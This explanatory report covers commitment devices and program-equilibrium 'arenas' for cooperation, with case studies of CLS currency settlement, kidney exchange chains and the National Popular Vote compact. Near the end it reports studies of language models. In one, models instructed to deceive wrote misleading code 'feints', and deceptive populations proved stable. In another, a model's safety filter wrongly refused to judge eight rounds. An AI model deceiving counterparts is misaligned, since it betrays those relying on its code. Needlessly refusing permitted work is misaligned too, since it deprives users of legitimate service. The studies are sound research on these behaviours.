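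When both players can commit, player 1's contract can respond to player 2's contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 could publish this rule: "If player 2 commits to always cooperating, I will defect with a probability just below 1/2. Otherwise, I will always defect." Accepting gives player 2 slightly more than 1 and player 1 almost 2.5, while refusing gives player 2 at most 1. Player 1 therefore takes nearly all the gains. If player 2 could also make payments, player 1 could demand that both cooperate and that player 2 pay almost 1, leaving player 1 with nearly 3. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach consider only definite actions. Without random choices or payments, player 1 could get no more than the 2 from mutual cooperation.

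With more players, the first to commit can get the others to act against a third party. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) considers an auction in which the highest bidders pay what they bid. Suppose the seller has two identical copies of an item, which three buyers value at 6, 7 and 8. Normally, the two highest bidders each pay slightly more than 6. But the buyer who values it at 8 could commit to bidding almost nothing if the others commit to bidding even less, and to bidding normally if they refuse.

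| Buyer's value | Gain in the normal auction | Gain if all accept the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | About 1 | 3.5 |
| 8 | About 2 | About 8 |

The other two buyers have equal chances of getting the second copy for almost nothing, so both accept. The seller's income falls from about 12 to almost 0.

Sellers can use the same method against a buyer. In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) describe a row of vendors selling identical ice lollies to a customer who values one at 1 and loses some of that value with every step. If each step leaves 90% of the value, competition normally limits the first vendor's price to 0.1. But the first vendor can charge the full 1 by committing to undercut any other vendor who refuses to charge even more. The vendors represent the operators who add transactions to a blockchain. Landis and Schwartzbach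 judged that the attack was not yet feasible, partly because most blockchains support too limited a set of instructions.

Sealed submissions remove part of this advantage. On a blockchain, each player can first publish a code that commits them to a program without revealing it, then reveal the program once all the codes are in. Anyone who doesn't reveal their program loses a bond. In the prisoner's dilemma, player 2 can then submit CliqueBot without having seen player 1's demand. If player 2 does this, player 1 gets only 1 by submitting the demanding program.

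But player 1 could still publish a separate smart contract beforehand that destroys a large deposit unless player 1 submits the demanding program. Player 2 would see this threat before choosing a program. Publishing the contract is a move outside the arena, so it breaks one of the five conditions. The adjudicator could search the blockchain for such contracts and exclude players who use them, but a player might hide one under another name.

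The arena's rules can make these threats less effective. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach compare two smart contracts that hold a buyer's payment until a seller delivers. One requires both sides to post a deposit and settles disputes by checking a digital fingerprint of the item. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 6 and the deposit is 3. A seller who commits first can refuse to deliver unless the buyer commits to disputing the delivery falsely. The buyer would lose the deposit by agreeing, but would gain 10 − 6 − 3 = 1 overall, compared with 0 if the seller doesn't deliver. The seller earns no more than from an honest sale, so only a malicious seller would do this, but the rules don't discourage it. A deposit above 4 would stop this version of the threat, though the full mechanism gives the seller another option that works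 with a deposit of any size.

The other contract uses an oracle that rules on disputes and is right more than half the time. A side that contests a dispute must post a deposit, which it loses if the oracle rules against it. The oracle might rule against the seller even when the buyer's complaint is false, so the seller has no reason to provoke a dispute. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that neither side can gain by committing first.

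They also show that other designs can be checked for this weakness quickly when there are only two players and each can see the other's moves. The designer of a small arena of that kind can therefore test its rules before opening it. With more players, the check is computationally hard in general.

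## Checking the conditions against existing institutions

Banks, hospitals and US states have each built an institution that makes one party's action depend on another's. The parties submit payment orders, promises or laws instead of programs, but the same four questions show whether such an institution is an arena and where it may fail:

- Is the underlying game a prisoner's dilemma?
- What do the players submit?
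- Who determines the result, and who enacts it?
- What is the fallback, and has anyone already lost something by then?

### Currency settlement at CLS

When two banks trade currencies, one may owe euros and the other dollars. The payments run through separate national systems with different opening hours, so one bank may pay hours before the other. CLS, a specialised bank that began settling trades in 2002, makes both payments or neither.

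The risk became clear in 1974, when Bankhaus Herstatt failed. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026), the German authorities closed Herstatt at 3.30 pm Frankfurt time on 26 June. Its trading partners had already paid it Deutsche marks that day and were waiting for dollars in New York, where it was still morning. Its New York bank then stopped all dollar payments from Herstatt's account, and the partners stood to lose everything they had paid.

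If paying counts as cooperating, each trade is a prisoner's dilemma, but a bank deliberately withholding payment is rarely the main danger. A solvent bank that withheld the dollars would still owe them, and other banks would probably stop trading with it. Herstatt failed to pay because the authorities closed it between the two payments. The threat of a larger penalty would not have protected its partners, since a closed bank cannot respond to incentives.

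After the failure, many banks delayed their own payments until they had confirmed that the other side had paid. This rule, like Howard's "do the same as the other", does not determine whether two banks that both follow it will pay. Banks waited for each other, and currency trading came to a halt. It recovered only after the major central banks signalled that they would supply enough money.

CLS makes this waiting unnecessary. Each bank submits an instruction to pay, and CLS settles it at the same moment as the matching instruction in the other currency. CLS therefore works like a mediator that makes both payments if both can go through and otherwise makes neither. It both decides the outcome and carries it out. A bank that knows its payment cannot go out alone has no reason to hold it back, so BIS expects such systems to keep payments moving in a crisis. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York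 oversees this adjudicator together with the other central banks whose currencies CLS settles.

CLS handles 18 currencies and settled an average of $8.11 trillion a day in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. That figure counts both sides of every trade, as Finance Magnates has explained, so it corresponds to about $4.1 trillion of trades. On its record day, 17 December 2025, CLS settled $22.9 trillion with only $100 billion of funding, less than 0.5% of the total, according to the trade magazine e-Forex. It needed so little because most of what each bank owed was offset by what other banks owed it. A more recent figure from CLS (2026) counts new trades instead of payments. Banks submitted $2.53 trillion of them a day in May 2026, 12.1% more than a year earlier.

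Many currency trades settle in other ways. In April 2025, the dealers that BIS surveyed settled more than $14 trillion a day, by these methods:

| Method | Share of the total | What a party can lose if the other side fails to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Both payments or neither, through CLS or a similar system | 36% | None of the money it paid |
| Payments within one banking group | 35% | Usually little, but a crisis can trap money in one part of the group |
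| Netting, in which two parties offset their trades and pay only the difference | 15% | Up to the difference |
| Accounts with timing controls, in which the dealer pays only after the client has paid or posted collateral | 3% | Little for the dealer, but the client may pay first and lose the full amount |
| Separate payments in full | 10% | The full amount |

The last group is still worth $1.4 trillion a day. About a quarter of it, $347 billion, qualified for a system like CLS, but the parties did not use one, in some cases because the trade missed the deadline. For the rest, the most common obstacle was a trading partner without access to such a system (57%). Other obstacles were an ineligible type of trade (37%), such as one that had to settle the same day, and an ineligible pair of currencies (36%). Some trades faced more than one obstacle.

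The unprotected share, excluding payments within banking groups, has fallen from 32% to 15% since 2006. Systems like CLS account for little of the fall, since their share rose only from 54% to 56%, while the share of netting rose from 12% to 23%. Netting reduces what a party can gain or lose when one payment fails, but it doesn't make either payment conditional on the other.

If a trade fails to settle at CLS, each side keeps the currency it was going to sell. This is a form of release, but it can still be costly. Suppose a bank has agreed to sell €100 million at $1.10 per euro. The trade fails, and by the time the bank finds another buyer, the price is $1.08. The bank gets $108 million instead of $110 million, a loss of $2 million. It may also have to borrow dollars if it needed them that day. Without CLS, it could have lost the whole €100 million.

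In this example, the other bank gains from the failure because it can now buy the euros for $2 million less. CLS's rule links the two payments but does not guarantee the trade, so a bank may still be tempted to let a bad trade fail. Financial penalties for failed trades and the fear of losing business have to deter it. These deterrents seem to work well, or few banks try it. BIS found that failed trades made up only 0.01% of the obligations settled in April 2025, and most of them involved financial institutions other than the large dealers.

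### Kidney exchange

A relative or friend may be willing to donate a kidney to a patient with kidney failure whose body would reject it. Two such pairs can sometimes help each other if each donor gives to the other pair's patient.

Each player is a donor-patient pair. A pair gets 3 if its patient receives a kidney and its donor keeps both kidneys, 2 if its donor gives a kidney and its patient receives one, 1 if there are no operations, and 0 if its donor gives a kidney and its patient receives nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma for donors who care only about themselves and their own patient. Donors who also care about the other patient, or about keeping their word, may not see backing out as a gain.

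Each pair submits a promise to donate, and nobody can force a donor to keep it. Healy and Krawiec (2012), in *Custom, Contract, and Kidney Exchange*, explain that no court would order surgeons to take a kidney from an unwilling person. Courts usually award money when they cannot order someone to keep a promise, but it is unclear whether a disappointed pair could claim any. US law forbids trading organs for "valuable consideration". Congress exempted swaps between pairs in 2007, but did not specifically address chains of donors, which were then new and rare.

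Healy and Krawiec think programmes could make a legitimate legal case for contracts, but the programmes reject them, partly because they rely on donors' goodwill and don't want donors to feel coerced. Damages might also backfire. Healy and Krawiec cite research by Bohnet, Frey and Huck which found that people broke contracts most often when enforcement was moderate. When enforcement is weak, people choose their partners carefully, and when it is strong, the law deters them from breaking contracts. If damages were modest, a donor might decide to pay them and keep the kidney.

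Under the rules of OPTN, the US transplant network, a donor may withdraw at any time and for any reason, and the hospital must obtain the donor's signature to confirm that they know this. Kidney exchange therefore fails, by design, the condition that a submission to a working arena must bind the player's real action.

#### Why surgeons operated at the same time

The organisers of the first kidney exchange recommended that surgeons perform all the donor operations at the same time. Otherwise, a donor could refuse to give a kidney after their own patient had received one. If all the donors are under anaesthetic at once, none of them can do this.

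Each donor and each patient needs an operating theatre and a surgical team, so a simultaneous swap between two pairs takes four of each, and one between four pairs takes eight. Simultaneous exchanges are therefore usually small. Hospitals may also allow some delay, which gives a donor whose operation starts later time to reconsider. According to a consent form from Hartford Hospital, donor operations should begin as close together as possible, ideally within 24 hours, and the patients' operations follow.

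Even a perfectly timed kidney swap gives less protection than CLS, because a bank can hold back a payment but surgeons cannot return a kidney they have removed. Under OPTN's rules, an operation that has begun continues even if another operation in the same exchange has to stop. If a surgeon finds a problem with one kidney after the other has been removed, one pair may give a kidney and receive nothing, even though everyone kept their promise.

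#### How chains limit the damage

A chain starts with a donor who has no patient of their own and is willing to give a kidney to a stranger. This donor gives to patient 1, whose own donor then gives to patient 2, and so on, so every pair receives a kidney before it gives one.

Suppose donor 1 backs out after patient 1 has received a kidney. Patient 2 loses the expected transplant, but donor 2 hasn't given anything, so pair 2 can join another exchange and gets 1 instead of 0. In a swap without a starting donor, one pair would have to give before receiving, and a broken promise could leave it with neither a transplant nor a donor to offer.

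Donor 1 is still tempted to back out of the chain, because pair 1 gets 3 if donor 1 backs out and 2 if not. If every donor cared only about their own pair, the chain would end after its first transplant. A chain limits the harm from defection but has to rely on the donors' motives to prevent it. It also needs someone to start it by cooperating unconditionally.

This protection depends on the order of operations. Some hospitals have run chains out of sequence, with a donor giving a kidney before their own patient received one. If the chain then breaks, the pair can be left with nothing.

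#### How often chains break

*Broken Chains and Reneging* (Cowan, Gritsch and colleagues, 2017) reviewed every transplant that the National Kidney Registry, the largest US exchange programme, arranged from 2008 to May 2016. The 1,748 transplants took place in 344 chains and 78 loops (swaps without a starting donor). Twenty chains (5.8%) and one loop broke.

Bridge donors give a kidney more than a day after their own patient has received one. Of the 407 bridge donors the registry used, 6 (1.5%) backed out without a persuasive medical reason. An earlier simulation assumed that 5% of waiting donors would back out each month and predicted that this would break 35% of chains. In the registry's records, donors backing out broke only 1.7% of chains.

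Most breaks had other causes. Eight chains broke because the bridge donor had a medical problem, such as a new cancer diagnosis, and four because a surgeon refused a kidney. Broken chains averaged 4.8 transplants and the others 4.6, so the breaks did not noticeably shorten the chains.

The rate averaged 1.5%, but it fell from about 13% in the first two years to 0.3% afterwards. Of the six cases that Cowan and colleagues list without a medical or surgical reason, five date from 2008 and 2009, when the registry used only 38 bridge donors, and one dates from 2012. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a new programme should not count on the lower rate from the start. The registry also came to depend less on bridge donors, using 3.2 per chain in 2009 and 0.7 in 2015.

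A donor who has changed their mind can give a medical excuse, which is hard to tell from a real problem. If all eight medical cases were excuses, the rate would be 14 out of 407, or 3.4%. One of the researchers worked for the registry, and the figures come from its own records. Still, even the higher estimate is far below what one would expect if most donors cared only about their own side.

The registry also screens donors with medical, surgical and psychiatric evaluations before they enter. This probably leaves a more committed group than a random selection of people, so we should not expect an arena open to anonymous strangers to match these rates.

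#### What happens to a patient left without a kidney

If a patient's donor has given a kidney but the patient has not received one, the registry tries to arrange a new chain that ends with that patient, even if another chain would produce more transplants. Cowan and colleagues found that every patient in a broken chain later received a kidney, usually within six months of rejoining the programme.

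OPTN runs a smaller exchange programme, which gives such a patient 1,000,000 priority points. These points ensure an offer if the patient matches a bridge donor or a donor without a patient, but OPTN does not guarantee a match. The patient gets no extra priority on the separate waiting list for kidneys from deceased donors.

These remedies help the victim without punishing the donor who withdrew, but they work only if the programme keeps its own promises. By late 2025, the National Kidney Registry had enabled nearly 12,000 transplants through exchanges, according to a New York Times investigation quoted in *NKR in the NYT* (2025). The investigation also raised questions about some of the promises the registry makes through its vouchers, which let a donor give now in return for priority for a chosen patient later. This reverses the order of a chain, so the patient depends on the registry instead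 of on another donor.

### The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact

Americans elect their president through 538 electors, and nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who wins that state. A candidate can therefore become president with fewer votes nationwide than an opponent, as happened in 2000 and 2016.

Members of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact have agreed to give their electors to the winner of the nationwide vote instead. A state joins by passing the compact as a law. The compact takes effect only when states with a majority of the electoral votes, at least 270, have passed it "in substantially the same form". The quotation is from Vermont's version of the law, the General Assembly's *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote*.

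#### A looser CliqueBot

Each state's law works somewhat like CliqueBot. It changes the state's behaviour only if enough other states have matching laws. This avoids the problem of who goes first, because a state that joins early keeps its usual way of choosing electors until enough others have joined.

But CliqueBot requires identical text, and the members' laws differ. The model text from National Popular Vote, the group that campaigns for the compact, opens membership to "Any State of the United States and the District of Columbia". The Massachusetts General Court's *An Act Relative to the Agreement Among the States* has only "Any state". In April 2026, Vermont made small changes to its wording, such as replacing "such states" with "the states". Two CliqueBots whose texts differed in any of these ways would defect against each other, but National Popular Vote still counts both states as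 members.

The looser test makes it easier for legislatures to join, but somebody has to decide which differences matter. A state might add an exception that let it keep its electors in a close election and argue that its law was still substantially the same. The compact does not appoint anyone to settle such a dispute, so the dispute would probably go to court.

The compact also doesn't need every state to join. A state's commitment takes effect only if the members together hold at least 270 electoral votes. This is like one of Heitzig's step functions, in which a player contributes only if the others contribute enough.

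#### Where the count stands

Virginia joined the compact in April 2026, bringing the membership to 18 states and the District of Columbia, according to NPR's *Virginia joins a national effort* (2026). The members have 222 electoral votes and need 48 more, according to National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*.

The midterm elections of November 2026 made this more likely. NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026) names five states that Democrats will fully control in 2027: Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Together they have 61 electoral votes. The compact would need at least four of the five, including both Michigan (15 votes) and Pennsylvania (19), because the other four would fall short if either stayed out.

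All five are battleground states, which get most of the attention in presidential campaigns and would lose this advantage under the compact. The governors or incoming governors of Pennsylvania and Nevada have said they are open to signing. Arizona's governor once supported the compact but has not commented recently. No state under Republican leadership has joined.

#### The withdrawal rule

A state can leave the compact, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term does not take effect until the next president or vice president has qualified for office. The current term ends on 20 January 2029, so a state must withdraw before 20 July 2028 to be out for the 2028 election. The compact governs that election only if its members hold at least 270 electoral votes on 20 July.

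These dates keep a state from waiting for the result and then deciding whether to honour the agreement. After the election, a member whose voters preferred the loser would gain by leaving, but in July nobody knows which members those will be. Nesov's coin-tossing adjudicator relies on the same idea. If too many states leave before the deadline, the compact doesn't apply and each state uses its ordinary rule.

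#### Who determines the winner and who enacts the result

Each member state's chief election official adds up the official vote counts from all the states and names the nationwide winner. Another official, or in some states the same one, then certifies the winner's electors for that state. The members have no common adjudicator, but every official should reach the same total. The compact requires members to publish the counts immediately, so anyone can check the sum.

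The total also includes votes from non-member states, which have not agreed to anything. Each state decides who may vote and how, so a non-member could change its voting rules and thereby affect how members' electors vote. Some important moves therefore remain outside the arena. A constitutional law professor told NPR that relying on 51 election administrators would create distrust, and argued for a single federal authority. John Koza, who chairs National Popular Vote, replied that the states already certify their counts and somebody only has to add them up.

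The compact includes no penalty for a member that breaks it. A legislature might try to repeal the law after the July deadline, or an official might refuse to certify the other party's electors. Somebody would then have to get a court to enforce the agreement before the electors meet in December.

#### Whether the compact can be enforced

The US Constitution forbids states to make agreements or compacts with one another without the consent of Congress. Opponents argue that this rule applies to the compact, and Congress has not consented to it. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November 2026 that there was "no doubt" the Justice Department would challenge the compact, going to the Supreme Court if necessary (Worcester 2026, *After Midterm Wins, Democrats Eye Replacing Electoral College With Popular Vote*).

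Supporters answer that the Constitution lets each state choose how to appoint its electors. They add that the Supreme Court has rejected arguments that similar compacts would harm the rights of non-members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Popular Vote (NPV) Initiative* (2019). National Popular Vote also disputes the objection that the withdrawal rule makes congressional consent necessary. Letting members leave at any time would weaken that objection, because the compact would look more like a set of independent state laws, but a state could then abandon it after its preferred candidate lost the election.

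The Supreme Court has not ruled on the compact, which has never been in force. A state deciding whether to join cannot yet know whether a court would hold the other states to their commitment.

#### Why it is not a prisoner's dilemma

Some members would be tempted to defect. Suppose all five battleground states join, so that members have 283 electoral votes and non-members have 255. A Democrat wins the nationwide vote, but the Republican wins Michigan and every non-member state. If Michigan keeps its commitment, the Democrat becomes president with 283 votes. If Michigan instead appoints Republican electors, the Republican wins with 255 + 15 = 270.

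A member would be less tempted to defect if a Republican won the nationwide vote and all the non-member states. The Republican would need only 15 more electoral votes, so nearly all the members would have to defect to change the result. The America First Policy Institute's *The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact* (2026), a brief against the compact, points out that in 2024 every member would have had to give its electors to Donald Trump, although most members are strongly Democratic. Trump won without the compact, so one member's defection would not have changed the result.

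The wider game still differs from a prisoner's dilemma, because not every player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A battleground state would lose influence under the compact, so it may prefer the present system even if every other state joins. A party that expects to do worse under a nationwide vote also has reason to object, since one party's gain in a presidential election is the other's loss. In a Pew survey that NPR cites, about 80% of Democrats but 46% of Republicans favoured a nationwide vote.

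A state that joins before the others also gives up nothing, because its law stays inactive, whereas a lone cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gets 0. Joining is therefore safe for a state that wants a nationwide vote, much as delegating to a mediator is safe in the prisoner's dilemma.

The compact would also decide the outcome for states that refuse to join. Once members with 270 electoral votes support the same candidate, non-members' electors cannot change the result. In an ordinary arena, a player who stays out can still affect its payoff through its own action. The compact is thus closer to a coalition of states that share a goal than to an exchange that benefits everybody it affects.

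The table applies the four questions to each of these institutions. It lists simultaneous kidney swaps and chains separately because they handle broken promises differently.

| | CLS | Simultaneous kidney swap | Kidney chain | National Popular Vote compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is it a prisoner's dilemma?** | Yes, but insolvency is a greater danger than temptation | Yes, for donors who care only about their own side | Partly: a donor can gain by backing out, but the next pair keeps its own donor | No: some states prefer the present system, and joining early costs nothing |
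| **What do the players submit?** | Payment instructions | Promises to donate | Promises to donate | State laws with substantially the same text |
| **Who determines the result?** | CLS | The exchange programme and the hospitals | The exchange programme and the hospitals | Each member's chief election official |
| **Who enacts it?** | CLS | Surgeons, if the donors still consent | Surgeons, if the donors still consent | Each member's certifying official |
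| **What is the fallback?** | Each side keeps its own currency, but may lose on the price | Nobody gives a kidney if the swap fails before surgery; afterwards, a patient left without one gets priority | The next pair keeps its donor and waits for another match | Each state chooses its electors in its usual way |
| **Can it enforce cooperation?** | Yes, for the two payments but not for the trade itself | Only once the donors are under anaesthetic | No, it relies on donors to keep their word | Uncertain until a court rules |

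## Testing how people and AI models behave in an arena

Most of the arenas described so far make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too. Theory rarely settles which one players will reach, or whether they will understand the rules well enough to reach the better one. Researchers have therefore tested arenas with people, hobbyists' programs, and language models.

### Giving each player a veto

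Economists have tested an arena, called the approval mechanism, that needs neither code nor a mediator. Two players first choose to cooperate or defect. Each then sees the other's choice and approves or rejects it. If both approve, their choices stand. Otherwise, both count as having defected and get 1 each.

Consider a player who cooperated and sees that the other defected. Approving can lead to a payoff of 0, while rejecting guarantees 1. After mutual cooperation, approving can lead to 2, while rejecting again gives 1. If both players expect each other to vote sensibly, the first choice has these payoffs:

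| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player cooperates.

However, if player 1 expects player 2 to reject every result, player 1 loses nothing by rejecting everything too, so the mechanism also has subgame perfect equilibria that end in mutual defection. Players avoid these equilibria if they rule out weakly dominated choices, first in the vote and then in the initial choice. *The Approval Mechanism Experiment* (Saijo, Okano and Yamakawa, 2015) shows that this reasoning leads to cooperation whether players care only about their own payoffs or also about reciprocity and inequality.

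Saijo and colleagues report that laboratory participants cooperated at a rate of 90% in the first round and 93.2% over all rounds. The first-round rate is more relevant to a one-shot arena because participants had no earlier rounds to learn from.

Saijo and Shen (2018), in *Mate choice mechanism for solving a quasi-dilemma*, prove that the same reasoning leads to cooperation in some other games, including coordination games and versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players have different payoffs. This makes the mechanism more useful in practice, since two sides rarely have the same amount at stake.

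A related design, the stay-leave mechanism, works for larger groups. Players decide whether to contribute, and if they don't all make the same choice, each contributor may withdraw. In the earlier three-player game, each contributed unit gives 0.6 to everybody, so a player who keeps a unit while the other two contribute would get 2.2. But each contributor gains 0.4 by withdrawing, so both withdraw, and the third player gets 1. In a laboratory test, cooperation averaged 86.6% over 15 periods and 96.0% after the fifth.

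Both designs require an arena that can undo a choice after the other players have seen it. That is possible with money in escrow but not with a donated kidney. A veto must also lead to enforced defection. If it released the players instead, one with a good outside offer could veto mutual cooperation.

### Payments offered before play

The economist Hal Varian proposed a compensation mechanism in which, before the game, each player can offer to pay the other for cooperating. Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, had participants play an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and then a version with such offers. Cooperation rose from about a quarter of choices to about half.

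The payoffs help explain why payments did not work better. With these payoffs, a player gives up 1 by cooperating, so an offer of 1.1 makes cooperating worthwhile. But each player wants to pay as little as possible, and in equilibrium both offers fall to exactly 1. Both players are then indifferent between cooperating and defecting, as with Jackson and Wilkie's promises, so a player who defects out of caution or spite loses nothing.

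In a laboratory comparison of the two mechanisms, first-period cooperation was 90% under approval and 63.3% under compensation. The compensation payments were one-sided promises, so the results do not measure how people would behave under a joint contract. A joint contract can set the payment well above 1 and should leave less room for mistakes.

### The 2013 program tournament

In 2013, hobbyists on the forum LessWrong entered 21 programs in a contest where programs could read each other's code (Mennen, 2013, *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*). Each program had ten seconds to examine its opponent's code and return C or D. It played every other program once, for the payoffs used here.

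The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. The winner, which defected about 80% of the time, scored 39 points from its 20 matches. Two programs that cooperated half the time came next, with 38 and 36. If every program had cooperated, each would have scored 40.

Luck explains much of this ranking. Three entries all cooperated every time but scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, the original winner came third with an average of 34.95, and the two coin-flippers averaged about 32.

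The new leaders mostly defected. The top program, which averaged 37.08, cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators. Against everyone else, it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that ran it twice before deciding would exceed the time limit and get 0 instead of 1. The runner-up behaved almost exactly like DefectBot. Another reader found that all but two of the programs that cooperated with the runner-up would also have cooperated with a simple DefectBot.

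Programs averaged 1.47 points a match in the reruns. With these payoffs, each cooperative move adds 1 to the players' combined score, so the programs cooperated on roughly half their moves. Cooperation was common, but entrants had not learned to withhold it from defectors.

Two rules also worked against mutual cooperation. Entrants could not copy each other's code, so a CliqueBot would have had no copy to cooperate with. And only the top scorer won the half-bitcoin prize, which gave entrants a reason to lower their rivals' scores. A designer who wants to test cooperation should reward players for their own scores instead of their rank.

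### Programs written by language models

Language models can now do much of what those entrants could not. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models understand other people's programs. They collected 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

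The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the names of the strategies. It was still right 84.2% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models had more trouble with programs that involve chance.

This skill is useful in an arena, but the test covers only part of what a player needs to know. FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, so a model could classify both correctly without identifying that only CooperateBot can be exploited.

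Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches, and each match lasted ten rounds. Before a new match, a model could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers ran this ten times for each pairing, with three kinds of instructions:

- Cooperative models had to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting the opponent.
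- Deceptive models had to maximise their payoff and could mislead the opponent through their code.
- Plain maximisers had to maximise their payoff, with no other guidance.

The pairs played two games. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains 1 for taking a coin of their own colour but loses 2 when the opponent takes one. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

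Another model, GPT-4o, classified the tactics in each program. The deceptive models made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they regularly used feints, meaning code that appeared designed mainly to mislead. Even so, they did not score much more than their opponents. The cooperative models lost a moderate amount to exploitation and often responded by adding defences.

The results were less reassuring when the researchers simulated selection by calculating how a mixed population would change if types with above-average payoffs became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, an entirely cooperative population was stable, but so was an entirely deceptive one. In the Coin Game, plain maximisers took over. Deception can therefore persist once it is common, even if it brings no great advantage in a single pairing.

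The experiment is weaker evidence about one-shot arenas, because the players could also respond to earlier matches. Their programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first match and much less in later ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also grew simpler over time and came to resemble tit for tat. Players in a one-shot arena have no earlier matches to respond to, so a designer would need to test them without that history.

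### A language model as the adjudicator

If a model can interpret programs, it can also interpret strategies written in ordinary language. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) tested nine short descriptions of strategies. In each round, one player, the dictator, either split 60 units equally with the other player or kept them all. A language model read both players' descriptions and made the choice that the dictator's description required. Every strategy played every other in both roles, and also played itself.

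The strategy of sharing only with those who would share in return came first. Always sharing came second to last, and always taking came last. However, cooperation requires a smaller sacrifice relative to its benefit in this game than in the prisoner's dilemma used here. Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as they lose by giving one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player gains only twice what the cooperator loses.

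When two players would each share only if the other did, their written descriptions allow either both to share or neither to share, as with Howard's conditional strategies. The adjudicating model chose sharing, although the descriptions did not require it. A different model could therefore produce a different outcome from the same descriptions.

Glass checked for this by having three models judge all 81 pairings. Any two models agreed on 94% to 98% of the decisions. That is encouraging, but the models could share the same mistake, and nine short descriptions are an easier test than a document written to mislead the adjudicator.

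One model also refused to judge eight of the rounds because its safety filter wrongly flagged one strategy description as a cybersecurity risk. Another model judged those rounds instead. An arena that uses a language model needs a rule for refusals, just as an arena for programs needs one for code that never halts.

### Mediators and contracts proposed by language models

Mediators and contracts spare the players from having to interpret each other's strategies. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published CoopEval, a set of tests that compares these designs across four games:

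- The prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs used here.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner. At the same time, the partner decides whether to share the returns.
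- In the public goods game, three players each keep or contribute 1 unit. The contributions grow by half, and all three players share the total equally.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels, so no option was called "cooperate". Every combination of models played each game three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. Developers have since released newer models, so the results are a better guide to how the designs compare than to how today's models would score.

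The models wrote the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player in a match proposed one, and the players then voted for every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, and a random draw broke ties. Each player could choose whether to delegate to a winning mediator, but a winning contract took effect only if all the players accepted it.

The table shows the average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what the players get if everybody defects and 1 is what they get if everybody cooperates. The scores for the individual games are calculated from the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

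| | No mechanism | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Public goods, three players | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| **Average** | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| **Average after selection for payoff** | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All the models except GPT-4o almost always defected when there was no mechanism. They mostly cooperated when there was one, and in their written reasoning they usually cited their own payoffs and equilibrium play. An arena is supposed to work this way, because it should not depend on the players being kind.

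Contracts had a higher average than mediators, but almost all of the difference comes from the three-player public goods game. The two designs performed about equally well in the three two-player games. The likely reason is that GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, and a single player who doesn't delegate can trigger the mediator's punishment. At least one of these two models appears in 56% of randomly chosen pairs, but in 70% of groups of three. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the dominant choice but still randomised to remain unpredictable.

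The models also wrote worse mediators for some games than for others. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating to the proposed mediator was an equilibrium 80% to 89% of the time. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. A designer can avoid this problem by supplying a tested mediator, but a group whose members can recognise a good proposal needs only one. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

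The last row of the table shows what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. Without a mechanism, this switching makes outcomes worse because it removes the few models that cooperate. With a mediator or contract, it removes the models that use the mechanism badly, and cooperation becomes nearly universal.

The theorem behind CoopEval does not predict these differences. Besides mediators and contracts, the theorem covers repeated play with the same partner and a reputation system that shows how new partners have behaved with others. All four can support mutual cooperation in equilibrium if another round is likely enough in the repeated games. Yet repeated play scored only 0.59 on average, and the reputation system scored 0.32 in one version and 0.23 in another that gave the models more information about their partners' past.

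### How much the players need to see

Players in an arena for programs may be unwilling or unable to reveal all their code. Duclaux and colleagues studied this situation in November 2026. In their setup, each program receives a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each, instead of its opponent's code.

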